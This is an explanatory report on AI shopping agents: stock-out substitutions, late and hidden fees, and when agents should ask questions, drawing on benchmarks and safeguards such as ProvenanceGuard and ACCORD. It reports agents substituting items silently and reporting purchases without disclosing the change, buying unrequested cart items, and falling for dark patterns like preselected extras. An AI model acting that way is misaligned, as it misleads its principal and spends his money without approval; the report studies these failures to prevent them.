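The shoppers didn't pay for anything, which may explain why price differences had no significant effect in the combined analysis. They could also reject a replacement easily. A real customer who rejects the only milk in the delivery has to do without it or go to a shop, so he might accept a carton that he would have turned down in the experiment. The researchers chose the replacements at random, but they couldn't randomise what people had bought before. Familiarity may make a product more acceptable, but people also tend to have bought the products they like.

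Earlier research mostly looked at shoppers who discovered for themselves that an item was out of stock. Hoang and Breugelmans report that in several of those studies, most people preferred switching to another item over delaying the purchase or trying another shop. In *Opportunities for Active Stock-Out Management in Online Stores*, Breugelmans, Campo and Gijsbrechts used an online experiment to compare three ways of handling a stock-out. The shop showed it immediately, showed it only when someone tried to buy the product, or showed it with a suggested replacement. The method affected both whether people bought that kind of product and which one they chose. How an agent reports a missing item may therefore influence the user's answer.

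### Complaints about real substitutes

Surveys cited by Hoang and Breugelmans found that 30% to 45% of shoppers were dissatisfied with the replacements they received. Some dissatisfied customers keep the product, so these figures are not rejection rates.

Which? surveyed 3,141 people in October and November 2023. According to its *Mushrooms instead of tampons*, the share of online shoppers who had received a substitute in their latest order ranged from 17% at Ocado to 56% at Asda. Asda, Sainsbury's and Morrisons each got two stars for their choice of substitutes.

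The strangest replacements included frozen pizza for tinned peaches and allergy tablets for an anti-allergy duvet. These are harmless because the mistake is obvious. Replacements that look right are more worrying, because a customer could easily put them away without noticing. One Tesco customer ordered lactose-free cheese and got regular cheese, and an Asda customer got food containing gluten instead of a gluten-free version.

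Which? collected these cases by asking people for their strangest substitution, so they don't show how often such substitutions happen. *Unknown item in bagging area*, a later Which? article, gives one of the few figures on frequency. Which? understands that Morrisons replaced just 0.3% of its poultry products with fish. It blames bad choices partly on computer-generated replacements and partly on staff who have targets to meet and give up looking for a sensible substitute.

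### Semi-skimmed lactose-free milk is out of stock

Suppose the principal orders a litre of chilled, semi-skimmed, lactose-free milk for £2.00, it sells out, and the shop has four possible replacements. A simple ranking might count how many of six features each replacement shares with the original: brand, size, and whether it is cow's milk, semi-skimmed, chilled and lactose-free.

| Replacement | Price | Shared features | Lactose-free? |
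|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary semi-skimmed milk, same brand, chilled | £1.40 | 5 | No |
| Lactose-free whole milk, same brand, chilled | £2.00 | 5 | Yes |
| Supermarket's own lactose-free semi-skimmed milk, long-life | £1.50 | 4 | Yes |
| Another company's oat drink, chilled | £1.70 | 3 | Yes |

Ordinary milk ties for first place and wins if the shop breaks ties by price. But if the principal is lactose intolerant, it is the only one of the four that doesn't meet his need. The ranking treats "lactose-free" as one of six features to count, when it should have ruled out ordinary milk first.

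He chose lactose-free semi-skimmed milk although the ordinary kind was available for 60p less. Few people pay extra for that by accident, so a picker or an agent should assume the choice matters unless something suggests otherwise. The best replacement still depends on why he wanted it.

| Reason for the order | Best replacement |
|---|---|
| He is lactose intolerant and wants semi-skimmed milk | The long-life milk |
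| He is lactose intolerant and loyal to the brand | The lactose-free whole milk |
| He is making a white sauce for a lactose-intolerant guest | The lactose-free whole milk, since extra fat does a white sauce no harm |
| Someone at home is allergic to milk | The oat drink, if its label confirms that it is safe |
| It was the last lactose-free carton he needed for a visitor, who has since cancelled | The ordinary milk, or none |

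Lactose-free milk still contains the proteins that cause milk allergies, so the original product was also unsafe for someone with a milk allergy. An agent that knows about the allergy should point this out instead of looking for the closest match.

Purchase history can also make the choice worse. The principal might buy ordinary milk every week for his children and lactose-free milk from the same brand for himself. If the lactose-free milk is out of stock, the signal that worked well for margarine and ketchup, a past purchase from the same brand, would favour the ordinary milk, which he can't comfortably drink. Hoang and Breugelmans didn't test dietary needs, so their acceptance rates don't show whether shoppers would accept such a substitute.

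Walmart suggests using "best match" for "everyday milk" and no substitutions for speciality ingredients. Lactose-free milk fits both categories, so the sensible setting for this shopper is a named lactose-free backup rather than whatever the shop considers similar.

### What AI agents do when the preferred item is missing

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 130 tasks in a simulated iPhone. The models were Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, several of which now have successors. In 13 of the tasks, the user's usual choice was unavailable. A good agent would notice this, tell the user and then choose something acceptable or stop.

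The agents asked about 0.2 questions per task on average. They asked 2.3 times as many in these tasks, but that was still only roughly one question for every two tasks. An out-of-stock item seems to prompt questions more reliably than a missing detail does, perhaps because it blocks the original plan.

Ning and colleagues describe three ways in which agents failed:

- **Searching until time ran out.** The user wanted another ribeye steak like one from a previous Costco order. The agent tried ten different searches, looked through the meat section twice and reached its 50-step limit with an empty basket. The user would have accepted a New York strip steak from another familiar store.
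- **Substituting silently.** The user asked to reorder a tumbler, which was cream. The agent noticed that cream might be out of stock, bought it in "Rose Quartz" and reported the purchase without mentioning the colour. The user would have accepted black.
- **Leaving the item out.** The user wanted a weekly restock from Trader Joe's, and every previous grocery order there had included Mandarin Orange Chicken. When the agent couldn't find it, it considered searching for other chicken products, then moved on to gnocchi. The user would have accepted grilled chicken strips.

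Choosing the tumbler's colour without asking is a clear silent assumption. The colour may sound trivial, but an agent that buys milk the same way could report "milk ordered" without mentioning lactose. Asking was also the only way for the agent to learn which alternatives the user would accept, so a longer search couldn't have replaced a question in these cases.

### What changes when an agent places the order

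If the milk is out of stock when the agent shops, the agent can look for a substitute itself. Unlike a human shopper, it can't see the shelf, so it depends on the shop's stock data being right. But it can read the ingredients of every milk on the site and check other shops without getting tired. It can also set a backup for each item in a 40-item order, which Baymard's participant didn't want to do.

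If the milk sells out after the agent has paid, the shop follows its own substitution process. An agent that skipped the replacement settings may have accepted "best match" on the principal's behalf without telling him. The shop will then message him to ask whether he wants a replacement for a product he may never have seen. If the message goes to an account nobody checks, Walmart's system accepts the substitution. Refusing it at the door is also difficult, because he can't recognise a substitute unless he knows what the agent ordered. The agent should therefore give him the original order and the list of substitutes before the delivery arrives.

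The timing of a substitution can also affect the price. When Tesco's staff substitute a more expensive product, the customer pays the price of the original item. But if the agent finds the item missing before checkout and chooses a more expensive one, the customer pays the full price.

Access to past orders seems to be an agent's greatest advantage over a human shopper, but it can also make the agent less likely to ask about details it can't infer. In iPrefBench, giving Qwen3.8-27B the 50 most relevant events from the user's history raised its score from 35% to 63% on preferences it could infer. But with the full history, it asked about 21% of the details it couldn't have known, compared with 34% when it had no history.

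If an agent knows the purpose of a purchase, it can pass that on in the shop's notes field. "Any lactose-free milk, otherwise leave it out" rules out ordinary milk but lets the picker choose any lactose-free milk in stock. According to Tesco's *Leaving notes for my personal shopper*, staff will try to follow such a note but can't always do so, so the principal still has to check the label.

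## Why does "find the cheapest" go wrong when fees appear late?

Unlike a substitution, a fee that appears late changes the price but not the product, often after the agent has finished comparing offers. "Cheapest" has a fairly clear meaning here, unlike "cheap". It means the lowest total price, but that total is hard for the agent to find.

Under partitioned pricing, a seller splits the price into parts, such as "$150 plus a $45 resort fee". If both parts are on the same page, an agent can easily add them up. Under drip pricing, the seller reveals the parts at different times, so the $150 appears in the search results and the $45 several pages later. A hidden fee is one that buyers are likely to miss, perhaps because it is behind a link or in a pre-ticked box. The terms overlap, since a seller can reveal a fee late and also make it hard to notice.

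### The $150 room that costs more than the $180 room

Suppose the principal asks for the cheapest hotel room in town for one night. Hotel A lists a room at $150 and adds a compulsory fee of $45. Hotel B lists a similar room at $180 and adds nothing. Leaving tax aside, an agent that sorts by the first price goes wrong like this:

1. It searches a booking site, which returns one price for each hotel.
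2. It sorts the results, which puts Hotel A first.
3. It opens Hotel A's page and selects the room and date.
4. The last page before payment adds the fee, which brings the total to $195.
5. It checks that the hotel and date are right, and pays.

The agent stopped comparing at step 2, before it knew either total. It may read the $195 correctly and still pay $15 too much, because Hotel A's checkout page doesn't show Hotel B. Choosing Hotel A fits a literal reading of "cheapest", since its room has the lowest listed price.

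Price filters cause a related problem. If the principal sets a limit of $190, both hotels pass the filter, although only Hotel B is within his budget once fees are added. With a limit of $175, the filter keeps the hotel that costs more after fees and removes the cheaper one, and neither is affordable.

The agent also has to know whether the hotel charges the fee per night or per stay. For two nights, Hotel A costs $390 if the $45 fee is nightly, which is $30 more than Hotel B. If the $45 is a single cleaning fee, Hotel A costs $345, which is $15 less than Hotel B.

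### The $60 fare that is cheaper only without a bag

Now suppose the principal wants the cheapest flight, and the agent finds two.

| | $60 fare, bag costs $55 | $95 fare, bag included |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller without a bag | $60 | $95 |
| Traveller with a bag | $115 | $95 |

The agent can know every price in this table and still not know which flight is cheaper. Going to the checkout doesn't help either, because the page still shows $60 if the agent doesn't add a bag.

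The agent doesn't know whether the principal has a bag, so if it books the $60 fare without mentioning bags, it has made a silent assumption that he doesn't. If he does, the mistake costs him $20. Booking the $95 fare for someone without a bag wastes $35. An agent that had to guess should therefore choose the $60 fare unless it thought the chance of a bag was above 64% (35 divided by 55). The chance might well be that high for a two-week holiday, but it wouldn't be for a day trip. If the principal is going to look at the result anyway, the agent can give him the information he needs by reporting "$60, or $115 with a bag".

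### How people respond to late fees

The best evidence comes from StubHub, a ticket resale website. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analyses an experiment there with several million users. Some users saw the full price, including fees, as they browsed, while others saw only the list price and learned the fee after selecting a ticket.

Blake and colleagues found that users who saw the fees late spent about 21% more than those who saw them upfront, and were 14% more likely to buy. If the 21% is an average over all users, including those who bought nothing, then the average purchase was about 6% larger. This fits their finding that people chose better tickets when the fees came late. The difference in quality explained at least 28% of the difference in revenue.

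Click data also indicated that late fees made tickets harder to compare. This part of the result carries over most clearly to agents, because an agent won't get attached to a front-row seat but still can't rank tickets by total price before it sees the fees.

People often stay with a bad choice even after they see the full price. Santana, Dallas and Morwitz (2020), in *Consumer Reactions to Drip Pricing*, ran experiments in which people chose between offers with optional extras. One offer had a lower base price but often cost more with the extras added. Participants chose it more often when the surcharges appeared late than at the start. Many kept it when the researchers let them switch, although this cost them money. Some thought starting again would be too much trouble, or assumed that the other company charged similar fees.

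An agent has less reason to do this, because it can go back to the search results with very little effort. But the agent that booked Hotel A did the same thing for a different reason. Its procedure had no step for going back.

### Why competition doesn't get rid of hidden extras

Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, explain why an honest seller may not win customers by advertising its rivals' hidden charges. Their main model covers extras that customers can avoid with some effort, so it applies better to the bag fee than to the compulsory hotel fee.

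Suppose a hotel sells breakfast, which for simplicity costs it nothing to provide. A share α of guests don't think about breakfast when they book, and will pay up to *p* for it once they arrive. The others expect a high price and can avoid it at a cost of *e*, for example by walking to a café. If the hotel hides the price, it charges *p* and earns α*p* per guest on average. If it reveals the price, it can't charge more than *e*, because everyone would go to the café. Hiding the price is therefore more profitable when

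α*p* > *e*

In an invented example, 40% of guests are unaware of a hotel's hidden $25 breakfast price, and guests would pay up to $5 to avoid walking to the café. Hiding the price earns the hotel $10 per guest on average, while revealing it earns $5. Hotels compete by passing these earnings on as cheaper rooms, so a room that would otherwise cost $100 costs $90 at a hotel that hides the breakfast price and $95 at one that reveals it.

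| | Breakfast price hidden | Breakfast price advertised |
|---|---|---|
| Room | $90 | $95 |
| Total for an unaware guest | $115 | $100 |
| Total for an aware guest, counting the trouble of the walk | $95 | $100 |

Guests who know about hidden fees get a better deal at the hotel that hides them, because guests who don't know subsidize the cheap rooms. If an honest hotel explains its rival's hidden fees to an unaware guest, that guest books with the rival. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

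A good shopping agent would make its user an aware guest. If enough people used one, the unaware share in this example would fall below 20% and hiding the price would no longer be profitable. But agents may also make extras easier to avoid, such as by ordering breakfast from the café. If that lowered the trouble of avoiding them from $5 to $1, hiding the price would be profitable even with only 5% of guests unaware. So we can't tell from the model whether shopping agents would make prices more open. An agent that sorts by the first price shown would add to the number of unaware guests.

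### Can an agent find the total on the seller's pages?

Sometimes the seller hasn't published enough information for any agent to find the total. de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, tested merchants' websites instead of agents. For each of four large merchants, they checked whether the public pages had enough information to answer a specific request with a fixed budget.

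One resort's rate page listed a nightly rate as including a compulsory charge but didn't mention tax, so an agent could read the whole page and still not know whether the stay was within budget. It could still reject the offer, because the resort's cancellation terms were clear and didn't meet the request. At another hotel, a compulsory nightly fee appeared for the site's default dates but not for the dates requested. An airline's total was clear because its fares included taxes and carrier charges.

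These results come from single visits to four companies, and the AI assistant that judged the pages had also helped design the test. The researchers then applied fixed rules to 330 merchants, nearly all retailers. The request was for one item, delivered to a New York address, for no more than the displayed price plus 25%. A simple program fetched the pages, and the rules could determine the total from them at only 18 merchants. They could not determine it at 178, because of tax in 137 cases and shipping in 41, and they reached no verdict at the other 134.

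The figure of 18 probably overstates the problem. Sales tax in New York City is 8.875%, so tax alone couldn't take an order 25% over the displayed price. The rules didn't account for published tax rates, and de Valois-Franklin and colleagues say they haven't yet decided whether an agent may use them. An AI model reviewed a sample of the verdicts on prices and terms and agreed with only 57% of the failures.

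Missing shipping charges may matter more than missing tax to a user who wants the cheapest offer. If two shops add the same rate of tax to the same item, the cheaper one stays cheaper. Shipping can change which shop is cheaper, because it can be free at one and $12 at the other.

### Do agents notice extras they didn't ask for?

Some sites add optional extras to the basket and leave the buyer to remove them. In July 2026, the travel app Hopper agreed to pay $35 million to settle a case brought by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC alleged that Hopper had promised "no hidden fees" but added preselected charges for a tip and for VIP support (Ruden, *Ancillary Fee Rules Rewound*). It also alleged that Hopper ignored complaints about hidden fees (Appel, 2026, *Travel app company ignored complaints about hidden fees, FTC alleges*).

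Several experiments have exposed agents to this kind of dark pattern, a design that manipulates users for the site's benefit. *SusBench* (2025) added dark patterns to real websites and found that agents and people were both particularly likely to fall for preselected options, misleading wording and hidden information, a category that includes hidden costs.

Other tests measured how often dark patterns work on agents overall. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025), agents fell for a dark pattern 41% of the time on average when the site contained a single one. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), dark patterns succeeded against agents in more than 70% of tasks, compared with 31% for people. Both rates cover many kinds of manipulation, so neither shows how often an agent would pay an unwanted tip. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested.

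Warnings in the prompt didn't reliably protect agents in *DECEPTICON*, even when each agent was given the right warning for the trick on the page, as if it had a perfect detector. One warning told the agent to remove items it didn't request, or to wait until all costs were clear before buying.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), one site added an extra product to the basket during checkout without clearly telling the user. An agent could catch this by checking that each charge on the final bill is for something the principal requested or can't avoid. It should remove any other charge or ask about it.

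### Which charges can a seller leave out of the first price?

The law determines how much of the total price an agent can expect to see in search results. Most laws on price display require sellers to include compulsory charges but let them leave out optional ones.

| Rules | What the first price must include | What the seller can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| US fee rule for live-event tickets and short-term lodging | Compulsory fees, such as resort and cleaning fees | Taxes, shipping and optional extras |
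| US airfare advertising rules | Taxes and all compulsory charges | Bags and other optional extras |
| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Taxes and compulsory charges, including delivery that the buyer can't avoid | Optional extras, and amounts the seller can't calculate yet if it explains how it will |
| EU consumer law in general | Taxes | Optional extras, and delivery charges if the seller lists them separately or, where it can't calculate them, warns that they may apply |
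| EU airfare rules | Taxes and charges that are unavoidable and foreseeable | Optional extras, which the airline must show at the start of the booking |

The first row comes from the FTC's *Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees*, in force since May 2025. It requires Hotel A to advertise $195, which would put Hotel B first and solve the problem. One of the FTC's examples is a $199 room with a $39 resort fee, which the hotel must advertise at $238. Sellers also can't treat a charge as optional if they add it through a preselected box. But the rule covers only tickets and lodging, so it wouldn't apply to the fees on Operator's $31 eggs.

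Leaving out tax can still change which room looks cheapest. Suppose one hotel lists a room at $180 in a city with a 15% room tax, and another lists one at $185 in a suburb with an 8% tax. The first looks $5 cheaper but costs $207 with tax, while the second costs $199.80. Both hotels can follow the rule as long as they add the tax before they ask for payment.

Airlines selling in the United States must include taxes in the fares they display, but not bag fees. In February, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, struck down a 2024 rule on disclosing airline fees because of a procedural error, and in July the government restored the earlier rules from 2011. Under *Notice of baggage fees and other fees* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, airlines only have to warn customers on the first screen with a fare that bag fees may apply and tell them where to find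 the fees. An agent comparing the $60 and $95 fares may therefore have to look up the $55 bag fee on another page. The airline can't add the bag by default, though, because the eCFR requires customers to opt in to optional services.

The other change is only a proposal. Airlines must currently display the total more prominently than its parts. The Department of Transportation's *Enhancing Flexibility of Air Fare Price Advertising* (2026) would let them show a part, such as the base fare, as prominently as the total. The department accepted comments until 21 August.

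One part of a price can be very misleading. *It could soon be harder to see the full price* (Petrow-Cohen, 2026) describes a JetBlue flight from Los Angeles to London with a base fare of $21 and another $328 in taxes and fees, including a $290 fee charged by the airline itself. An agent that took the number next to "fare" would record 6% of the full price. Showing the full price in large type may not prevent this, since many agents read a page as text and don't see the size of the letters. A clear label such as "total" would help them more.

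The UK's rules took effect in April 2025 and cover most consumer sales, so they apply to many fees that the FTC's rule doesn't. Under EU law, consumers don't have to pay additional charges that the seller didn't disclose before the sale, and they can reclaim money they paid for preselected extras. Under both systems, the agent still needs to know whether the consumer has a bag. In a 2014 case about the airline Vueling, the EU's Court of Justice held that airlines may treat checked luggage as an optional extra.

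### Taking each offer to the checkout

When sellers' public pages don't give the total price, the agent can start a purchase with each seller and stop before paying. It then sees the compulsory fees, tax and shipping for the actual dates and address, so it can compare what the principal would pay each seller.

The agent rarely has to find the total for every offer. If fees can only raise the price, an offer's total is never lower than its first price. The agent can check offers in order from the lowest first price and stop once the next first price is at least as high as the lowest total so far.

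| Hotel | First price | Total at checkout | Cheapest total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $150 | $195 | $195 |
| B | $180 | $180 | $180 |
| C | $185 | Not needed | $180 |
| D | $210 | Not needed | $180 |

After Hotel A, the agent has to check Hotel B because $180 is less than $195. It can then stop, because Hotel C's room can't cost less than $185. Two checkouts are enough even if the search returned 50 hotels. The shortcut fails if a site lowers the price at the end, for example with a members' discount. It also needs more checkouts when many offers have low first prices and large fees.

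Each checkout can also cause problems for sellers, other customers and the principal. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues kept their programs out of baskets and booking pages because seemingly harmless steps can reserve scarce stock, create customer records or trigger messages. An agent that checks five flights might briefly hold five seats when the principal needs only one. The principal may also have to give his name, address and email to companies he will never buy from. Each checkout also brings the agent close to the payment button, so it could make a purchase he hasn't approved if its confirmation step fails.

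Some sites block the agent before it gets that far. In a separate check of 555 merchants' sites, two programs that identified themselves as automated both failed to read the home page at 19% of the sites, and at 43% of the 35 travel sites. An agent working inside the user's own browser may do better. The researchers tried one on three sites where the others had failed, and it got into all three. If the agent still can't see a seller's total, it should name that seller when it reports the cheapest offer, so that the user can check the price.

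## When should an agent look things up, ask, or go ahead?

An agent can open another checkout page without taking up the principal's time, but a clarifying question interrupts him. The question is worth asking only if the answer is likely to save him more than the interruption costs. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, *L* what a wrong guess would cost the principal, and *c* the cost of the question. The agent should ask when

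*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a question costs the principal $1 of attention. Dividing that by the loss gives the error chance above which the agent should ask.

| Purchase | Cost of a wrong guess | Ask if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| A jar of jam | $3 | 33% |
| A ticket that he can change with $10 of trouble | $10 | 10% |
| A non-refundable ticket | $400 | 0.25% |

The loss from a mistake can be smaller or larger than the item's price. If the principal would eat the wrong jam anyway and enjoy it slightly less, the loss might be 50 cents, so a $1 question isn't worth asking, however likely the mistake is. If ten people are waiting for brunch, buying too few eggs can cost him far more than the price of the eggs.

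An agent could skip the question only if it would be right at least 399 times out of 400. Nobody can estimate an error chance that small (0.25%), so in practice the rule means checking every expensive purchase that can't be reversed, which is a good argument for approval before payment. Estimates of *p* matter more for purchases with moderate stakes.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) presents an assistant that uses the same comparison. It asks only if the value of asking, minus a penalty for the question, exceeds the value of acting now. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested such a rule on flight booking, online shopping, medical diagnosis and the game 20 Questions. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 points of utility when the penalty for asking was high.

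The simple rule assumes that the answer is correct and settles the matter. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on agents that remember users' preferences, works out what happens when answers can be wrong. If the agent faces two options and follows whatever answer it gets, the chance ε of a wrong answer adds directly to the threshold:

*p* > *c*/*L* + ε

If 5% of answers are wrong, the threshold rises from 33% to 38% for the jam and from 0.25% to 5.25% for the $400 ticket. An agent that weighs the answer against its other evidence can do better.

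Asking the shopper may also not help. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that shoppers often can't answer questions about product features because they haven't formed a preference yet, and that examples and explanations help them form one.

### Build What I Mean: two speakers and a priced question

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) uses a game called Build What I Mean to study the choice between guessing and asking. A speaker tells a language model which coloured blocks to stack on a grid. Some instructions leave out a colour or a number. For example, the speaker might ask for three blue blocks and then "two blocks" beside them. Most listeners would make the second stack blue too.

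One of the two speakers, Pragmatic Pia, leaves out a detail only when it matches the previous stack, so the usual inference is always right. The other, Literal Lisa, leaves out as many details, but the usual inference is right for only four of her 12 incomplete instructions. Each speaker also gives eight complete instructions. The model sees the intended structure after every attempt, so it can learn which speaker the inference works for.

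A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and asking a question loses 5. The model can ask one question per instruction and always gets a correct answer, so asking earns 10 − 5 = 5 points. If the model guesses correctly with probability *q*, guessing earns 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*), or 20*q* − 10, on average. Asking is therefore better when *q* is below 75%. The rule above gives the same result, since a wrong guess scores 20 points less than a correct one and a question loses 5, which makes asking better when the chance of error is above 5/20, or 25%.

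With these payoffs, a model should soon stop asking Pia and start asking Lisa about every gap, but none of the three models did. In a separate version of the game, in which they couldn't ask questions, the models rated their confidence in each structure from 1 to 4. The table shows how much lower their ratings were for Lisa's incomplete instructions than for Pia's, next to their behaviour when they could ask. The last column is calculated from the accuracy and the number of questions.

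| Model | Drop in confidence with Lisa | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures | Points per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.28 | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |

GPT-5.1 lowered its confidence most with Lisa but never asked her anything. Gemini asked both speakers, Lisa and Pia, about nearly every gap in their instructions. It built more structures correctly than GPT-5.1 but earned fewer points, because it lost points by asking Pia questions whose answers it could have inferred.

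A builder that made the usual inference every time, never asked and made no other mistakes would score 240, more than any of the three models scored. One that asked about every gap would score 280, and one that knew from the start to ask only Lisa would score 340.

People were more sensitive to who was speaking. In an earlier study with the same instructions, participants could type a question but got no reply. Half of them asked at least once, and those who did asked about 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's.

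When Bila and colleagues asked the models to compare the two speakers, the models found Pia easier to follow but wrongly thought Lisa left out more. An agent that makes this mistake with two people who share a grocery account might ask both to write longer requests, when it could safely fill one person's gaps from past orders and only needs to question the other.

The totals imply just four sessions per model in the version with questions, and newer models have since replaced all three. A drop in confidence doesn't by itself show that a model should have asked, because a rating of 3 out of 4 isn't a probability of 75%. But GPT-5.1 was clearly wrong not to ask a speaker whose gaps misled it two times out of three. When questions carried no penalty in a pilot, the models asked about almost every gap, which suggests that they could recognise the gaps but had trouble judging when a question was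 worth the penalty.

### Estimating whether a question is needed

An agent can have low confidence because a shop sells forty similar shirts or because the user never mentioned a size, but only the missing size calls for a question. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) therefore had models separately report their confidence in the next action and their uncertainty about the request at each step. The uncertainty score runs from 0 for a complete request to 1 for one that lacks critical details, and the agent has to ask when the score is 0.5 or higher.

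Matsnev tested this in WebShop, a simulated online shop, after removing details such as colour and material from half the requests. In one baseline, the agent reported a single confidence number. In another, it could also see its earlier numbers. The table gives each method's F1 score, calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of the agent's questions that concerned incomplete requests, and recall is the share of incomplete requests it asked about.

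| Model | One number | One number, with memory | Two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The split helped every model, but only GLM-4.7 beat the F1 of 0.67 that an agent would get by asking every time, with 50% precision and 100% recall. GPT-5.1 did badly, asking nearly three-quarters of its questions about requests that were already complete.

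Reporting two numbers instead of one also lowered GPT-5.1's success rate in the ordinary version of WebShop, from 31.9% to 26.1%. In the runs that failed only with two numbers, agents often reasoned about whether the request was complete and gave little thought to the purchase itself. The models were overconfident as well, so an agent that applied the asking rule to their unadjusted numbers would ask too rarely. Newer models have since replaced most of the five tested.

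Another approach scores a question by how much its answer reveals. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to ask questions on behalf of a larger agent. Its reward was

*R* = (1/*n*) × [log P(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − log P(*G* | *x*)]

*G* is the user's true goal, written as *n* tokens (words or parts of words). *x* is the conversation so far, *Q* is the question and *A* is the answer. The reward is positive if the exchange raises the probability the model assigns to the true goal, negative if it lowers it, and zero if the model doesn't ask a question.

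Deng and colleagues trained it on retail tasks from τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, then tested it on new retail tasks and on airline tasks. It worked with five agents: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4-32B, all of which now have successors.

| Who asks the questions | Average success | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 23.6% | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B, without special training | 23.0% | 2.6 |
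| The trained Qwen3-1.7B | 27.3% | 1.2 |

Fewer questions worked better here because they were better chosen. The Qwen3-8B agent succeeded 13.2% of the time with a version trained to score well on a judge's ratings of question quality, compared with 15.4% with no questions at all, so highly rated questions can still be useless. Missing information also explained just a small part of that agent's failures, since it succeeded only 18% of the time even when it got the full goal at the start.

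Information gain ignores the stakes, so a question about a jar of jam gets the same reward as one about a $400 ticket if both remove the same amount of doubt. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) comes closer to the asking rule. It gives agents planning problems that a solver can work out exactly, and the solver calculates how much worse the plan could be if a given fact stays unknown. Some of the missing facts don't change the best plan, so the problems can be used to identify agents that ask about everything.

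An agent can also look for gaps without estimating probabilities, by tracing each value in its planned action to a source. If it plans to order six eggs for Sunday, the day comes from the request and the address from the account, but the number six may have no source. ProvenanceGuard, a safeguard built by She and colleagues, uses this idea. Before an action that changes something, such as a payment, a language model checks whether the chosen tool suits the task and whether evidence supports each value. The evidence can be indirect. For example, if the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month, that supports a payment of $1,700. The model then checks whether the evidence supports any other action equally well. It does this without seeing the proposed action, so that it doesn't just find reasons to approve it.

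She and her colleagues compared this with simply asking the same model whether an action was misaligned, and averaged the results over 11 models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and Qwen families.

| | Direct question | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Missed bad runs, mostly underspecified requests | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Missed bad runs, mixed office tasks | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Stopped good runs, mostly underspecified requests | 10.9% | 14.5% |
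| Stopped successful runs, mixed office tasks | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The third row covers only 34 runs, too few to tell whether the small increase is real. The checks cost about a cent per case, compared with a third of a cent for the direct question. They also treat every unsupported value alike, so the agent still needs the asking rule to decide which gaps to ask about.

### Look before asking

An agent should first look for missing information in the shop, the account or the calendar. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist. The cart already holds three other items from earlier browsing, and an agent that goes straight to "place order" buys those too. It can avoid this by opening the cart, comparing it with the list and ordering only the items that match. The user may not have mentioned the old items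 because he had forgotten them.

ACCORD adds a second agent that steps in before every action that would change something. This agent rereads what the first agent has seen and looks up missing facts, using only commands that can't change anything. It then approves the action or sends it back with the evidence but without its own opinion.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on AppWorld, which simulates nine everyday apps, including ones for shopping and email. The baseline was ReAct, a standard method in which an agent alternates between reasoning and acting.

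| Model | Ordinary tasks, ReAct | Ordinary tasks, ACCORD | Harder tasks, ReAct | Harder tasks, ACCORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 63.7% | 78.0% | 42.0% | 62.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.1% | 92.3% | 73.4% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.4% | 81.5% | 63.1% | 69.8% |

GPT-5 mini scored slightly lower, at 60.1% and 40.1%, when it criticised its own plans without looking anything up. It often rejected good actions because of wrong assumptions about the apps. Newer models have since replaced all three, but they still need to open a cart to see what is in it.

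The timing of a lookup matters. Telling GPT-5 mini to explore the apps at the start reduced its success on ordinary tasks to 61.9%, perhaps because the useful facts were far back in its context by the time it needed them. In a sample of 30 failed AppWorld runs, the agent never fetched the necessary information in 11 and fetched but ignored it in 10. An agent should therefore check the cart just before it pays, even if it looked ten minutes earlier.

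ACCORD's second agent has instructions to approve an action if the lookups don't settle whether it is right. This lets tasks continue in a test with no user to consult. In a real purchase, the agent should apply the asking rule at that point.

### What agents gain by asking

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed information from complete tasks to measure the value of asking questions. A language model splits each task into pieces, such as the goal, a limit or the location of a file, and rates how badly the task would fail without each piece and how easily an agent could guess it. The method starts by removing the pieces that matter most and are hardest to guess. It can delete a piece, replace it with something vague ("the file") or put a generic phrase in its place.

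Pu and colleagues then ran agents on the altered tasks to see how each deletion affected the results. In some tasks every attempt failed, in others the results varied, and in the rest the agents reliably worked out the missing information. They also removed cases where the deletion created a different but complete task. For example, deleting "between 18 and 34" from a request for a list of users leaves a sensible request for all users.

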